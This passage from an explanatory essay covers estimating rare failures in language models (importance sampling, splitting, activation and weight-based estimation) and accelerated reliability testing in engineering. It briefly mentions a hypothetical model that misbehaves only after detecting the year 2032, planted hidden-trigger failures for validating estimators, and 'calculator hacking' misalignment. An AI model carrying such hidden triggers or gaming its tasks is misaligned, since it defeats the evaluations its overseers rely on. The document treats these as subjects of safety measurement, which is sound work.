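The comparison provides little evidence about much rarer failures. Ten thousand ordinary samples cannot confirm a probability far below one in 10,000, and the comparison left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful response. One published estimate, for the model Phi-4, is about one in 200 billion, which may be right but is far too low to check with 10,000 samples.

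Yang and colleagues tested estimates for much rarer events against independently estimated probabilities. They trained a copy of the model to produce a chosen event more often, using a smooth score, called a surrogate, that rises as the model gets closer to the event. They penalized the copy for moving too far from the original. They tested over 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma 2 with about 2.6 billion.

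For events rarer than one in ten million involving the presence of particular tokens, the importance sampling method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included in the comparison. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error across repeated runs averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. This is strong evidence that importance sampling can measure how often a very rare failure occurs once the tester has specified the failure and found a suitable surrogate. The experiments did not test whether the method can find failures that nobody has thought of.

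### Rewriting a response step by step

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapted a technique from statistical physics. They used TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters that writes children's stories, and asked how often its stories would be very hard to read. Their readability index $\phi$ rises with the length of words and sentences. They sampled from tilted distributions,

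$$p_\lambda(y)\propto e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}\,p(y),$$

which favour hard-to-read stories when $\lambda$ is negative. To do this, they repeatedly cut a story at a random point, had the model rewrite the rest, and accepted or rejected the new version. The acceptance rule ensures that the stories follow the tilted distribution in the long run. They then combined samples from several strengths of tilt and reweighted them.

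The method used eight million generations to reach stories with properties estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion samples, according to the lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. For comparison, Dorman and colleagues drew about four million ordinary stories, far too few to check such an estimate. Doubling the number of rewriting steps changed some tail estimates by nearly 100%, so the researchers think those estimates are probably right to within an order of magnitude.

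Many of the hardest stories to read repeated a syllable dozens of times to form one enormous word, and none were sophisticated prose. The model gave this repetitive text a surprisingly high probability, although nothing like it was in the training data. A curve fitted to ordinary stories would probably have revealed little about this mechanism. The search could reach it because each extra syllable raises the readability index slightly, which creates a gradual path from an ordinary story to nonsense.

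Many failures lack a gradual path that a search can follow. Dorman and colleagues say that when a property is zero for almost all responses, testers need a smoothly varying substitute that correlates with it. Yang and colleagues ran the same kind of search on events with known probabilities and found none rarer than about one in 100,000.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, also known as subset simulation, breaks one rare event into a series of less rare ones. Let $F_1, F_2,\dots,F_m$ be increasingly severe events, each of which can happen only if the one before it happens. Then

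$$P(F_m)=P(F_1)\prod_{j=2}^m P(F_j\mid F_{j-1}).$$

To estimate the chance that an ordinary case scores above 7, a tester draws 1,000 cases and keeps the top 100, which score above about 1. The tester makes small random changes to those 100, rejecting any change that takes the score below 1, until there are 1,000 cases above 1. About 100 of these score above 2, and the tester repeats the process with them. After seven levels, the estimate is $0.1^7$, or one in ten million.

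This takes 6,400 evaluations, because each level after the first needs only 900 new cases. If the cases at each level were independent, the standard error would be about 25%. Ordinary sampling would need about 160 million cases to match that. In practice the modified cases resemble one another, so the error is larger.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used splitting in a method called RareTrap. RareTrap needs only a model's responses, so it works on commercial models whose internals are secret. Each prompt starts as 200 random numbers, which RareTrap converts into 40 tokens using another model's numerical representations of tokens. Small changes to the numbers produce related prompts. Eshra and colleagues measured responses of at least 20,000 tokens and extreme repetition.

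For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the successive thresholds were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. After 3,700 evaluations, the estimated probability of a response reaching 20,000 tokens was 0.000335. The same number of ordinary samples would have contained about one response that long, so splitting probably gave a much more precise estimate.

Eshra and colleagues also say that RareTrap can work with as few as 200 evaluations, but it does so only when at least 20 of the first 200 prompts cause the behaviour. RareTrap then stops and reports the ordinary sample fraction. This happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models, including one in which Phi-4-reasoning exceeded the length limit on all 200 prompts. Tests of rarer behaviour took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations.

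The estimates depend strongly on how the artificial prompts are built. For NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2, the estimated chance of an overlong response was 0.545 with prompts built from its own token representations and 0.0093 with prompts built from those of a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues say the estimates do not describe how often users would see these behaviours. They checked RareTrap against direct sampling in four settings and claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those settings covered.

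### When the search misses a mechanism

In the worked example, importance sampling and splitting both measured the ordinary cases accurately. Adding the second mechanism back raises the true chance of a score above 7 from one in 10,000,000 to about one in 100,000.

Suppose the stretched proposal triggers the second mechanism only once in a billion draws. A run of 10,000 draws will almost certainly miss the mechanism. The tester will report a failure rate of one in ten million with a standard error of 6%, an estimate about 100 times too low.

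The method is still unbiased, so its average over all possible runs is correct, but this is little help to the tester because no single run comes close to the true failure rate. About one run in 100,000 includes a case from the second mechanism. That case has a weight of $10^{-5}/10^{-9}=10{,}000$, which raises the run's estimate to about 1, as if every case failed. If the proposal can never trigger the second mechanism, the average is wrong too.

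Splitting goes wrong because the second mechanism has no milder version. The first 1,000 cases have a 1% chance of including an example of it, and all later cases come from small changes to earlier ones. If those changes never turn an ordinary case into an example of the second mechanism, a run that starts without one reaches 7 through ordinary cases alone. If the first 1,000 do include an example, it survives each selection and multiplies about tenfold per level, and the final estimate is about 100 times too high.

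| Method | Usual estimate | How often | Estimate otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 ordinary draws | 0 | 94% | 1 in 6,400 |
| Splitting with 6,400 cases | 1 in 10 million | 99% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Importance sampling with 10,000 draws | 1 in 10 million | 99.999% | about 1 |

Ordinary testing is the most likely of the three to encounter the second mechanism. It also gives a valid upper limit on the failure rate, which by the rule of three is about one in 2,100 after 6,400 cases without a failure.

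Importance sampling gives a valid lower limit on the failure rate. The weights are never negative, and a proposal distribution that misses some failures can only lower the estimate's expected value. By Markov's inequality, the estimate exceeds 20 times the true failure rate at most 5% of the time, so dividing it by 20 gives a 95% lower limit, however poor the proposal. That limit may be high enough to justify stopping a release, but it cannot show that a system is safe.

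A tester can get some protection by taking half of the 10,000 draws from the original system. No weight can then exceed 2, so a single surprising case cannot ruin the estimate. But for a mechanism the search misses, only the 5,000 ordinary draws limit its probability, to at most 3/5,000.

Angell and colleagues blend the models at every token, which gives a weaker guarantee. If the original model supplies a tenth of the probability at each token, the weight of a response could reach $10^{20}$ after 20 tokens. Removing refusals also seems unlikely to raise the rate of unrelated failures, such as those caused by the bugs in Anthropic's serving software.

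Yang and colleagues state that the weights observed in a sample cannot show that the proposal covers failures that have not appeared. In their small artificial example, most samples missed the region that the proposal undersampled and so greatly underestimated $\chi^2$. Training the proposal can make coverage worse, because it may shift probability towards failures that are easy to find and away from the rest.

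### Extrapolating from activations

Some failures are practically impossible to find by searching, even though their probability is easy to estimate by reasoning. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) discusses a failure that depends on a hash function, which turns an input into a scrambled string of bits. Suppose a model fails only when a 256-bit hash of its input equals one particular value. Nearby inputs have unrelated hashes, so the results of a search don't show whether it is getting closer. Someone who understood the model could still estimate the failure probability at about $2^{-256}$.

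Wu and Hilton studied a simpler task, which they call low-probability estimation. The aim is to estimate how often a small language model's top prediction for the next token will be a particular rare token, given the exact distribution of the model's inputs. They compared four methods on models with one, two and four layers.

Two of the methods used importance sampling over inputs. One shifted the probabilities at each position independently towards tokens that would raise the target token's score. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, favouring changes that raised the score.

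The other two methods, called activation extrapolation, used the model's internal values on ordinary inputs. The simpler one fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then calculated how often the gap would close. The second divided the model's final activations into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and recombined parts from different inputs, so a sample of 1,000 inputs gives a million combinations.

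Importance sampling usually beat activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton held out four input distributions until the end, which reduces the risk that they tuned the methods to the test. They estimated the true probabilities from $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) samples. An output with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times, so the comparison is noisy for the rarest outputs.

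Fitting a normal curve to the score gap is itself a tail extrapolation, so it can miss a failure mechanism absent from the sample. Recombining activations from different inputs can do better when a failure needs two familiar conditions at once. Suppose each condition occurs independently in 1% of inputs and affects a different part of the activations. A sample of 1,000 inputs would have only about a 10% chance of including an input with both conditions. Pairing the first part from each input with the second part from every input gives a million combinations, and about 100 of them would have both. Recombination would still miss any mechanism that needs a condition absent from the sample.

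### Calculating from the weights alone

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, has since tried to estimate a network's behaviour without running it on any inputs. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of doing this at least as well as random sampling. The center hopes to catch mechanisms that testing would not trigger. In a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

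A single artificial neuron shows how such a calculation works. Suppose it has two independent inputs, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and multiplies them by weights of 3 and 4 before adding them. From the weights, we can calculate that the sum is normal with standard deviation $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. If the neuron replaces negative sums with zero, it follows that its average output is $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 1.99, and that the chance of its output exceeding 25 is about one in 3.5 million.

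In later layers the inputs are no longer exactly normal, so the calculation needs corrections. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by tracking cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, and the higher ones measure departures from normality. The method updates them layer by layer until it reaches the output.

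They tested the method on simple networks called multilayer perceptrons, with 256 neurons per layer and random, untrained weights. For the same amount of computation, the best versions of the method had about a thousandth of sampling's squared error on networks with two hidden layers, and between a hundredth and a tenth on networks with four. On networks with eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

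They also estimated the probability that an output would exceed a high threshold in networks with four hidden layers. Using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples, the method had an error below 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000. That many samples would usually contain no examples. The method outperformed others until probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695. These comparisons are based on arithmetic operations, and the method often took longer to run than sampling.

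This success does not yet carry over to trained networks. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) explains that the method starts from normal distributions and tracks the simplest departures from them, but training can make particular complicated departures much more important.

In the worked example, adding the second mechanism raises the average score by only 0.02% and the variance by 0.5%, but raises the fourth cumulant by 47%. A calculation that stopped at the variance would therefore mostly miss the change. Yet a layer of 256 neurons has about 180 million distinct fourth-order cumulants, and a rare mechanism might affect only a few of them. The center hopes to give the method "advice", updated during training, about which departures to track.

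Estimating a model's behavior from its internals remains difficult even for very small trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained models, includes one with 432 parameters. The center would consider it a major breakthrough for such estimates to match the accuracy of random sampling on that model and most of the other larger ones in the collection. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the center's executive director writes that nobody can predict from GPT-5.6's internals how often it solves randomly generated mathematics problems. The director also gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete.

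A calculation from weights also needs a probability distribution over inputs. The tests used normally distributed numbers, but nobody has a formula for the requests that users will send. If the assumed distribution gives no probability to inputs that mention 2032, an exact calculation will give a probability of zero for a failure triggered by that date, which is the correct answer for that distribution.

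### How to validate these methods

Developers can test an estimator on failures they have planted themselves. One team could train a model to misbehave under a condition that occurs in exactly one input in a million, and a second team, not knowing the condition, could estimate how often the model misbehaves. Keeping the condition secret would test whether the estimator works without the guidance it had in the tests by Yang and colleagues, which supplied a surrogate for each event.

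A good score on planted failures is weak evidence about other kinds, because failures that arise naturally in training may be harder or easier to detect.

Developers should also hold back whole failure mechanisms when developing the estimator. Wu and Hilton held back input distributions, which tests whether a method works on new inputs. A stricter test of altered models would tune them on one type of failure, such as compliance with harmful requests, and then measure another, such as misuse of tools. If the method worked only on the type used for tuning, its low estimates for other types would be weak evidence that those failures are rare.

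Agreement between methods is useful when they miss different kinds of failure. In the worked example, importance sampling and splitting both usually give one in ten million, and both are wrong because they reach high scores through ordinary cases. A large ordinary sample would be a better check. For a failure that depends on a hash, a calculation from the weights would be a better check than another search.

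Comparing the mechanisms that two searches find can also suggest how many remain undiscovered. Suppose one search finds 20 mechanisms, another finds 15, and 10 appear in both. The second search found half of the first search's mechanisms, so if it also found half of all mechanisms, there are about 30 in total. The two searches found 25 different mechanisms, which leaves about five undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same easy mechanisms, and it leaves out any mechanism that neither search can find.

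## Whether a forecast needs knowledge of the failure mechanism

Manufacturers were making rare failures common in tests long before anyone did so with language models. The builders of a communications satellite may have eight months to test parts that must work for 10 or 15 years. In accelerated life testing, they run the parts hotter, at higher voltage or more often than in normal use, then extrapolate from the early failures to normal conditions. A tail forecast instead extrapolates from common cases to rare ones, but both methods assume that future failures will arise in the same way as those already observed. Reliability engineers have decades of experience with cases where that assumption was wrong.

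### Extrapolating from hot tests to normal use

The simplest way to speed up a test is to use the product more often. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, give the example of a washing-machine bearing that typically lasts 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week it lasts about 10 months, if the faster schedule doesn't change how many loads it can survive.

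For products that age chemically, engineers usually raise the temperature. The Arrhenius model gives the rate of a simple chemical reaction as

$$R(T)=\gamma_0\exp\left(-\frac{E_a}{kT}\right),$$

where $T$ is the temperature in kelvin, $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $\gamma_0$ is a constant of the material. The activation energy $E_a$ is roughly the energy needed to start the reaction. The acceleration factor, which is the number of times faster the product ages in the test than in use, is then

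$$AF=\exp\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}}-\frac{1}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)\right].$$

Suppose an electrical part held together by adhesive normally runs at 50 °C (323.15 K) and engineers test it at 120 °C (393.15 K). With $E_a$ in electronvolts, $1/k$ is 11,605, so the exponent is $6.39\,E_a$. If $E_a$ is 0.5, the factor is 24.5, and 1,000 hours of testing correspond to about 2.8 years of use. Escobar and Meeker base this example on a real part, for which experience put $E_a$ between 0.4 and 0.6, giving factors from 12.9 to 46.4. The forecast is therefore uncertain by a factor of more than three even if the engineers have the right mechanism.

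Escobar and Meeker's first guideline is that the test must produce the same kind of failure that occurs in the field. They say the best justification for extrapolating is detailed physical or chemical knowledge of how heat or voltage affects the failure, but they also accept extensive experience with similar products. The test data provide little support for extrapolating, because few units fail near normal conditions. In one test of an electronic device, 14 of 15 units failed at 80 °C but none of 30 failed at 10 °C, the device's normal temperature. Escobar and Meeker also cite the engineer R. A. Evans, who thought acceleration factors of 10 reasonable but dismissed much larger ones as "figments of the imagination and lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic".

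### How one mechanism can mask another

Meeker and Escobar warned engineers about these extrapolations in *Pitfalls of accelerated testing* (1998). Kempe applies their nine pitfalls to solar panels in *Experimental Considerations for Estimating Degradation in PV Modules* (2023). The masked failure mode is the pitfall closest to the problem of an absent component. Heat speeds up a mechanism with a high activation energy far more than one with a low activation energy. In a hot test, the first mechanism can destroy every unit before the second causes any failures, even if the second would cause all the failures in normal use.

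Suppose a product can fail in two ways. Its seal hardens, with an activation energy of 1.0 electronvolts, or a joint corrodes, with an activation energy of 0.3. At 120 °C the seal lasts 1,000 hours and the joint 5,000. For simplicity, all units are identical. The Arrhenius model gives these lifetimes:

| Temperature | Seal (hours) | Joint (hours) | Fails first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 °C | 1,000 | 5,000 | Seal |
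| 110 °C | 2,160 | 6,300 | Seal |
| 100 °C | 4,870 | 8,040 | Seal |
| 80 °C | 28,300 | 13,600 | Joint |
| 50 °C | 598,000 | 34,000 | Joint |

An engineer who tests at 100, 110 and 120 °C sees only seal failures. The failure times lie exactly on an Arrhenius line, which forecasts a life of 68 years at 50 °C. In use, the joint corrodes through in less than four years. The joint fails before the seal only below about 92 °C, where a test takes at least 14 months to produce a joint failure.

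Examining the broken units would confirm that the seal had failed every time. However, at 100 °C the joint has used up 60% of its life by the time the seal fails, so an engineer who measured corrosion would have warning of the joint's failure. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), measuring gradual degradation often gives more information than waiting for the same number of units to fail. To do this, though, the engineer has to know which property to measure.

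Kempe points out that one standard method for rating plastics makes masking more likely. Testers raise the temperature until something fails, which favours mechanisms with high activation energies. If a forecast is really necessary, Kempe recommends an acceleration factor of only 6 to 10, which means testing a 25-year product for 2.5 to 4.2 years, though manufacturers very rarely do this.

Severe tests can also cause failures that never happen in use. *Reliability Data Analysis Experiences* (Meeker, 2016) describes how engineers tested high-voltage insulation at five levels from 100 to 361 kilovolts per millimetre to forecast its life at 50. The highest level introduced a new kind of failure. Unusually early failures at the severe end make the fitted line steeper, so the forecast life at the mild end is too long. Meeker therefore fitted the line again without the highest level.

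Other pitfalls on the list are that hand-built prototypes may lack flaws that appear in mass production, and that the supplier whose parts last longer in a hot test may have the worse parts in normal use. Heat can also slow a failure, for example by lowering the relative humidity that drives corrosion. A later list by Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos adds extreme extrapolation and accelerated tests of whole systems. The National Research Council likewise considers accelerated tests most useful when one mechanism predominates and depends on a single type of stress.

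Meeker recounts that General Electric stopped accelerated tests of a new refrigerator compressor after a year without a failure. By 1987 more than a million were in service. The first failed after a year and a half, and nearly all would eventually have failed early. Replacing them cost over \$450 million. In 1972 AT&T introduced a radically new battery with a forecast life of 70 years based on an accelerated test. Problems began in 1978, and the company had to replace a large proportion of the batteries. A test without failures or a forecast of long life can therefore be badly misleading, although a wrong curve for a known mechanism could have the same result as a masked mechanism.

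### Metal fatigue beyond ten million cycles

Metal parts can crack after many repetitions of a load that would be harmless if applied once. To measure this fatigue, engineers load samples repeatedly at different stresses and plot the stress against the number of cycles to failure. For ordinary steels the curve flattens out, and samples below a certain stress, called the fatigue limit, seem to last indefinitely. Standard tests stopped at about ten million cycles and treated any longer life as infinite.

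Bathias notes in *Gigacycle fatigue of bearing steels* that car engines exceed 100 million cycles and large ship engines reach a billion. A conventional fatigue-testing machine running at 100 cycles a second needs almost four months to reach a billion cycles, while an ultrasonic one running at 20,000 cycles a second needs about 14 hours.

Longer tests found failures below the supposed limit. Bathias found that cracks in bearing steels started at the surface in samples that failed between 100,000 and a million cycles. In samples that lasted more than ten million cycles, cracks started inside the metal, mostly at inclusions, which are tiny particles of other material such as aluminium oxide.

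Engineers traditionally take the fatigue limit from short tests and subtract three standard deviations, which they expect to make failure very unlikely. For one bearing steel, this gave a safe stress of 905 megapascals, but Bathias measured a fatigue limit of 809.8 at ten billion cycles. The standard deviation was about 10, so the measured limit was more than nine further standard deviations below that stress. The scatter in short tests did not measure the risk from longer use. *Relation Between Endurance Limits and Thresholds in the Field of Gigacycle Fatigue* (Bathias, 2000) reports that the limits at a million and a billion cycles differed by about 10% for steels and 30% for aluminium and nickel alloys.

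Furuya, Hirukawa and Takeuchi (2019), in *Gigacycle fatigue in high strength steels*, explain the pattern with two curves, one for surface cracks and one for internal cracks. A part fails by whichever type of crack breaks it first. The surface curve flattens out by ten million cycles, and the short tests had correctly measured that limit. But the internal curve keeps falling, so in high-strength steels internal cracks cause failures at stresses too low for surface cracks to do so.

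The type of test can also affect how flat the curve looks. Japanese tests that bent a rotating sample produced a curve with a more pronounced plateau before internal failures began. Bending puts the most stress on the surface and none on the centre, whereas pulling and pushing stresses the whole cross-section. Bathias tested one of the same steels by pulling and pushing, found no plateau, and attributed the difference to how the two tests distribute stress.

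Metals may not all behave this way. In *The Fatigue Behaviors of a Medium-Carbon Pearlitic Wheel-Steel with Elongated Sulfides*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2021) found clear fatigue limits in a railway-wheel steel tested for up to a billion cycles. Their finding contrasts with the title of an earlier paper by Bathias (1999), *There is no infinite fatigue life in metallic materials*. Failures could still occur at higher counts. *Mean-stress sensitivity of an ultrahigh-strength steel* reports one in another steel after 25.6 billion cycles. No finite test can establish that a metal will last forever, although a failure can disprove a particular limit.

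### The argument that trust requires a known mechanism

These cases suggest a general argument against trusting any extrapolation that lacks a physical explanation:

1. A fitted curve reflects only the mechanisms that produced cases in the sample.
2. A mechanism that produced no cases leaves no trace in the sample.
3. Any reason to trust the forecast beyond the sample must therefore come from outside it.
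4. Only knowledge of the failure mechanisms can provide such a reason.

Reliability engineers come closest to holding that no extrapolation deserves trust without knowledge of the failure mechanism. Sandia National Laboratories' *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* (2015) discusses an extreme case in which engineers test a few units at one very high stress, see no failures, and claim to have demonstrated a level of reliability. The claim depends on how the probability of failure changes with stress, and the surviving units provide almost no information about that.

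The first premise is hard to dispute. A curve fitted to seal failures describes seals.

Sornette's work on dragon-kings suggests a reply to the second premise. An extreme event with its own mechanism may be missing from the record of sizes, but warning signs may still appear in other measurements. In one of Sornette's examples, a composite material is under a constant load, and small cracks emit bursts of sound whose energies follow a power law. The final rupture releases many times more energy than the largest earlier burst, so a curve fitted to the bursts would not predict it. Sornette argues that such events are often partly predictable because the system's behaviour changes as it approaches a tipping point.

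This is a good reason to measure more than the risk score. Measuring a corroding joint also gives warning of failure. But the method works only if the failure develops gradually and someone monitors the right quantity. The compiler bug in Anthropic's serving software gave no such warning while a workaround concealed it. The second premise therefore holds for the scores the analyst fits the curve to, but not always for everything the analyst could measure.

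The third premise follows from the limits on what anyone can learn about a rare component from a sample. Even the rule of three depends on knowing, from outside the sample, that the test cases came from the same conditions as normal use.

The fourth premise is much weaker. Even Escobar and Meeker do not accept it in this form, since they allow experience with similar products as a justification. There are at least three other sources of outside information.

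### A track record on similar systems

Suppose a company has made lifetime forecasts for 20 earlier products and knows the error in each. If a new product is similar enough that each of the 21 is equally likely to have the largest error, the chance that the new one does is 1 in 21, or about 5%. The company can therefore be about 95% confident, without knowing why the products fail, that the error in the new forecast will not exceed the largest of the previous 20.

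A long record can justify a lot of trust in a model. Escobar and Meeker quote the statistician Wayne Nelson's remark that if the Arrhenius model does not fit data on motor insulation, "the data are suspect rather than the relationship".

The weak point is the assumption that the new product resembles the old ones. AT&T's battery was a radically new design, so the record of earlier batteries could not support a forecast for it. Solar-panel makers had a similar problem with a new material. Their industry had developed its qualification tests over many years, partly from failures in the field. Kempe reports that a low-cost polyamide sheet for the backs of panels passed all these tests in about 2009 and then failed after about four years outdoors. Testers could have exposed the weakness by combining ultraviolet light and heat and then repeatedly changing the temperature. The qualification tests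 never guaranteed a long life, but the case shows that a new material can fail in a way that tests based on older materials miss.

Deciding which products are similar often requires some knowledge of how they fail. A change of paint probably does not affect a battery's life, but a change of seal might. This knowledge can be much less detailed than a physical model, and random selection can sometimes replace it. If a factory picks 20 units at random from a batch of 10,000 and tests them for their full working life, it has good evidence about the typical life of the rest without knowing how they fail.

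People who make empirical forecasts can rely on a track record within a limited range. Jones and colleagues, for example, forecast only for sets that a developer could have run in full. Their position is reasonable for a developer who wants to save money on tests, who could run the full set on 20 models, check the forecasts, and use small samples for the next model of the same kind. The record would support the forecast only up to the size of the full sets.

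A record of 20 successes also gives no indication of how bad the exception could be. The 1-in-21 chance covers both a forecast that misses by slightly more than the others and one that misses by a factor of a million.

### Limits on inputs and harm

A designer can sometimes make an unseen mechanism matter less without having to predict it. A pressure-relief valve opens at a set pressure whether the cause is a blocked pipe, a faulty heater or something nobody has considered. A payment system with a daily spending limit can't spend more than that amount in a day, whatever error occurs.

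If the loss in any one use is limited to \$1,000, for example, 10,000 test uses without a failure are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that an unseen mechanism adds at most about 30 cents per use to the average loss. Restricting inputs reduces the range of conditions a forecast must cover. A switch that turns a device off above 60 °C removes the need to forecast its behaviour at 90 °C.

This approach fits the view of Nassim Taleb, the former options trader who popularised the term "black swan" for rare events with huge effects. Sornette says Taleb's theory treats such events as unpredictable. Someone who holds this view can accept the first three premises and still doubt that knowledge of mechanisms will help, because people seldom have a theory of an event that nobody has imagined. Taleb advises limiting exposure to such events rather than trying to calculate their probability.

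The designer still has to know that the limit will hold. A relief valve can stick, and the corrosion that blocks a pipe might also jam the valve. But understanding one valve is much easier than listing every way a chemical plant could build up pressure. The limit must also apply to the harm that matters. A spending cap on a payment system, for example, does not stop it from publishing customers' bank details.

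Some harms cannot practically be limited. An aircraft cannot simply switch itself off in flight, so its designers still need evidence about rare failures.

### Probabilities from development history

A developer could also estimate the chance that a hidden mechanism exists from how often earlier products had one. Suppose 5 of the last 50 products had a serious mechanism that appeared only after release. The developer might start with a 10% probability that the new product has one too. If such a mechanism would affect one use in 100,000, then after 10,000 tests without a failure the probability is

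$$\frac{0.10\times0.99999^{10{,}000}}{0.10\times0.99999^{10{,}000}+0.90}\approx 9.1\%.$$

The tests have barely changed the estimate, which comes almost entirely from the history when a test is of the usual size. A more optimistic developer who started at 1% would end at 0.9%, so the two would still disagree by a factor of ten. The first developer's estimate would fall to 0.6% only after about 300,000 tests without a failure.

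This makes the history worth debating openly, but that history can be very short. Williams and colleagues know of one significant new kind of misalignment, calculator hacking, across three OpenAI releases. One case in three releases is a poor basis for estimating a probability, and the next model might differ from all three.

Past experience works better when it concerns a mechanism that has already appeared. Meeker describes a bearing part of which 6 had failed among 1,703 in service. The specification required that no more than 10% should fail within 8,000 hours, but no unit had run for longer than 2,220. Meeker fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for lifetimes, with several fixed values for the number that governs how quickly the failure rate rises with age. The time by which 10% would fail then follows from each fit:

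| Assumed Weibull shape | Hours until 10% have failed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6,500 |
| 2 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 2,600 |

If experience with similar parts put the Weibull shape within this range, the engineers could conclude that the part would probably miss its specification, though they could not say by how much. That experience would narrow the choice of curve for the observed mechanism, but it would not rule out another mechanism that might make the true life even shorter.

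### Why knowing one mechanism does not exclude another

Even a good physical model describes only the mechanisms its makers have thought of. Metallurgists who understood surface cracks explained the fatigue limit as the stress at which small cracks start to grow and then stop. Their explanation was correct for surface cracks but did not rule out cracks starting elsewhere. Longer tests revealed failures that started inside the metal, and engineers developed models for them afterwards.

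A physical explanation can also be wrong. In the early 1980s, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory studied the clear plastic that seals solar cells. In the experiments Kempe describes, samples kept in the dark at 105 °C turned yellow after 800 hours, but samples that also received strong ultraviolet light did not. The laboratory concluded that heat created a coloured compound and ultraviolet light bleached it. It expected the plastic to last 20 to 30 years.

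Panels at what was then the world's largest solar plant, built in 1983, lost 8% to 12% of their output each year. Researchers first blamed yellowing plastic, but later tests suggested that corrosion of the cells' metal contacts was a bigger problem. The plastic did darken in the field, because bleaching it requires oxygen and the solar cells kept oxygen away from most of the plastic above them. The laboratory's samples were bare or had open edges, which let oxygen in. The plant's glass also let through ultraviolet light that the laboratory's glass had blocked. The laboratory had a chemical explanation, but it left out the role of oxygen, and the laboratory's forecast did not cover corrosion of the contacts.

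Experts can disagree about a mechanism even after finding it. Bathias recorded the surface temperature of steel samples and concluded that more than 92% of a very long fatigue life passes before a crack begins. Furuya and colleagues concluded that the slow growth of a small internal crack takes up most of the life. The growth theory had seemed implausible because a crack that advanced by one atomic spacing in each of a billion cycles would grow to several hundred millimetres, far more than the width of the sample. Furuya used brief changes in the load to leave visible marks on the fracture surface, which showed that small cracks grew unevenly and advanced by much less than one atomic spacing per cycle on average.

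The forecast depends on the choice of model. Under an earlier crack-growth model, steel with the largest inclusions in one set of tests would have a fatigue strength near 300 megapascals at ten billion cycles, which Furuya and colleagues consider extremely unlikely. They revised the growth law to depend on crack size as well as the stress at the crack tip. The revised model fits the data better and gives a strength of about 500 megapascals at a billion cycles, even for inclusions 100 micrometres across.

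To rule out all other mechanisms, an engineer needs a different kind of knowledge, such as a physical limit that applies to every mechanism. For example, a sealed battery cannot release more energy than it contains, however it fails. Such limits can be valuable when they exist, but they are often too loose to be useful. A battery can catch fire without exceeding its energy limit.

Knowledge of a mechanism is still useful for choosing what to extrapolate. Murakami (1994), in *Inclusion Rating by Statistics of Extreme Values*, started from the fact that large inclusions cause fatigue failures in hard steel. Murakami measured the inclusions that had broken 34 samples of a tool steel and fitted an extreme value distribution to their sizes. The fit predicted that the largest inclusion in 100 samples would measure about 138 micrometres (the square root of its area, seen along the direction of the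 load). A second formula converts the size into a fatigue strength:

$$\sigma_w=\frac{1.41\,(H_V+120)}{(\sqrt{\text{area}})^{1/6}},$$

where $H_V$ is the hardness of the steel and $\sigma_w$ is in megapascals. For a hardness of 654, this gives about 480. A rule based on hardness alone would give about 1,050. Murakami's predicted lower limits agreed well with the scatter in the tests.

This tail extrapolation has a ratio of only about three and uses the quantity that causes the failure. It would be less reliable if another mechanism took over. Furuya and colleagues found that a type of steel sample that normally cracked at the surface could crack internally after absorbing hydrogen. Their strength predictions cover only round oxide inclusions, so a forecast for steel with long sulphide inclusions would need new tests.
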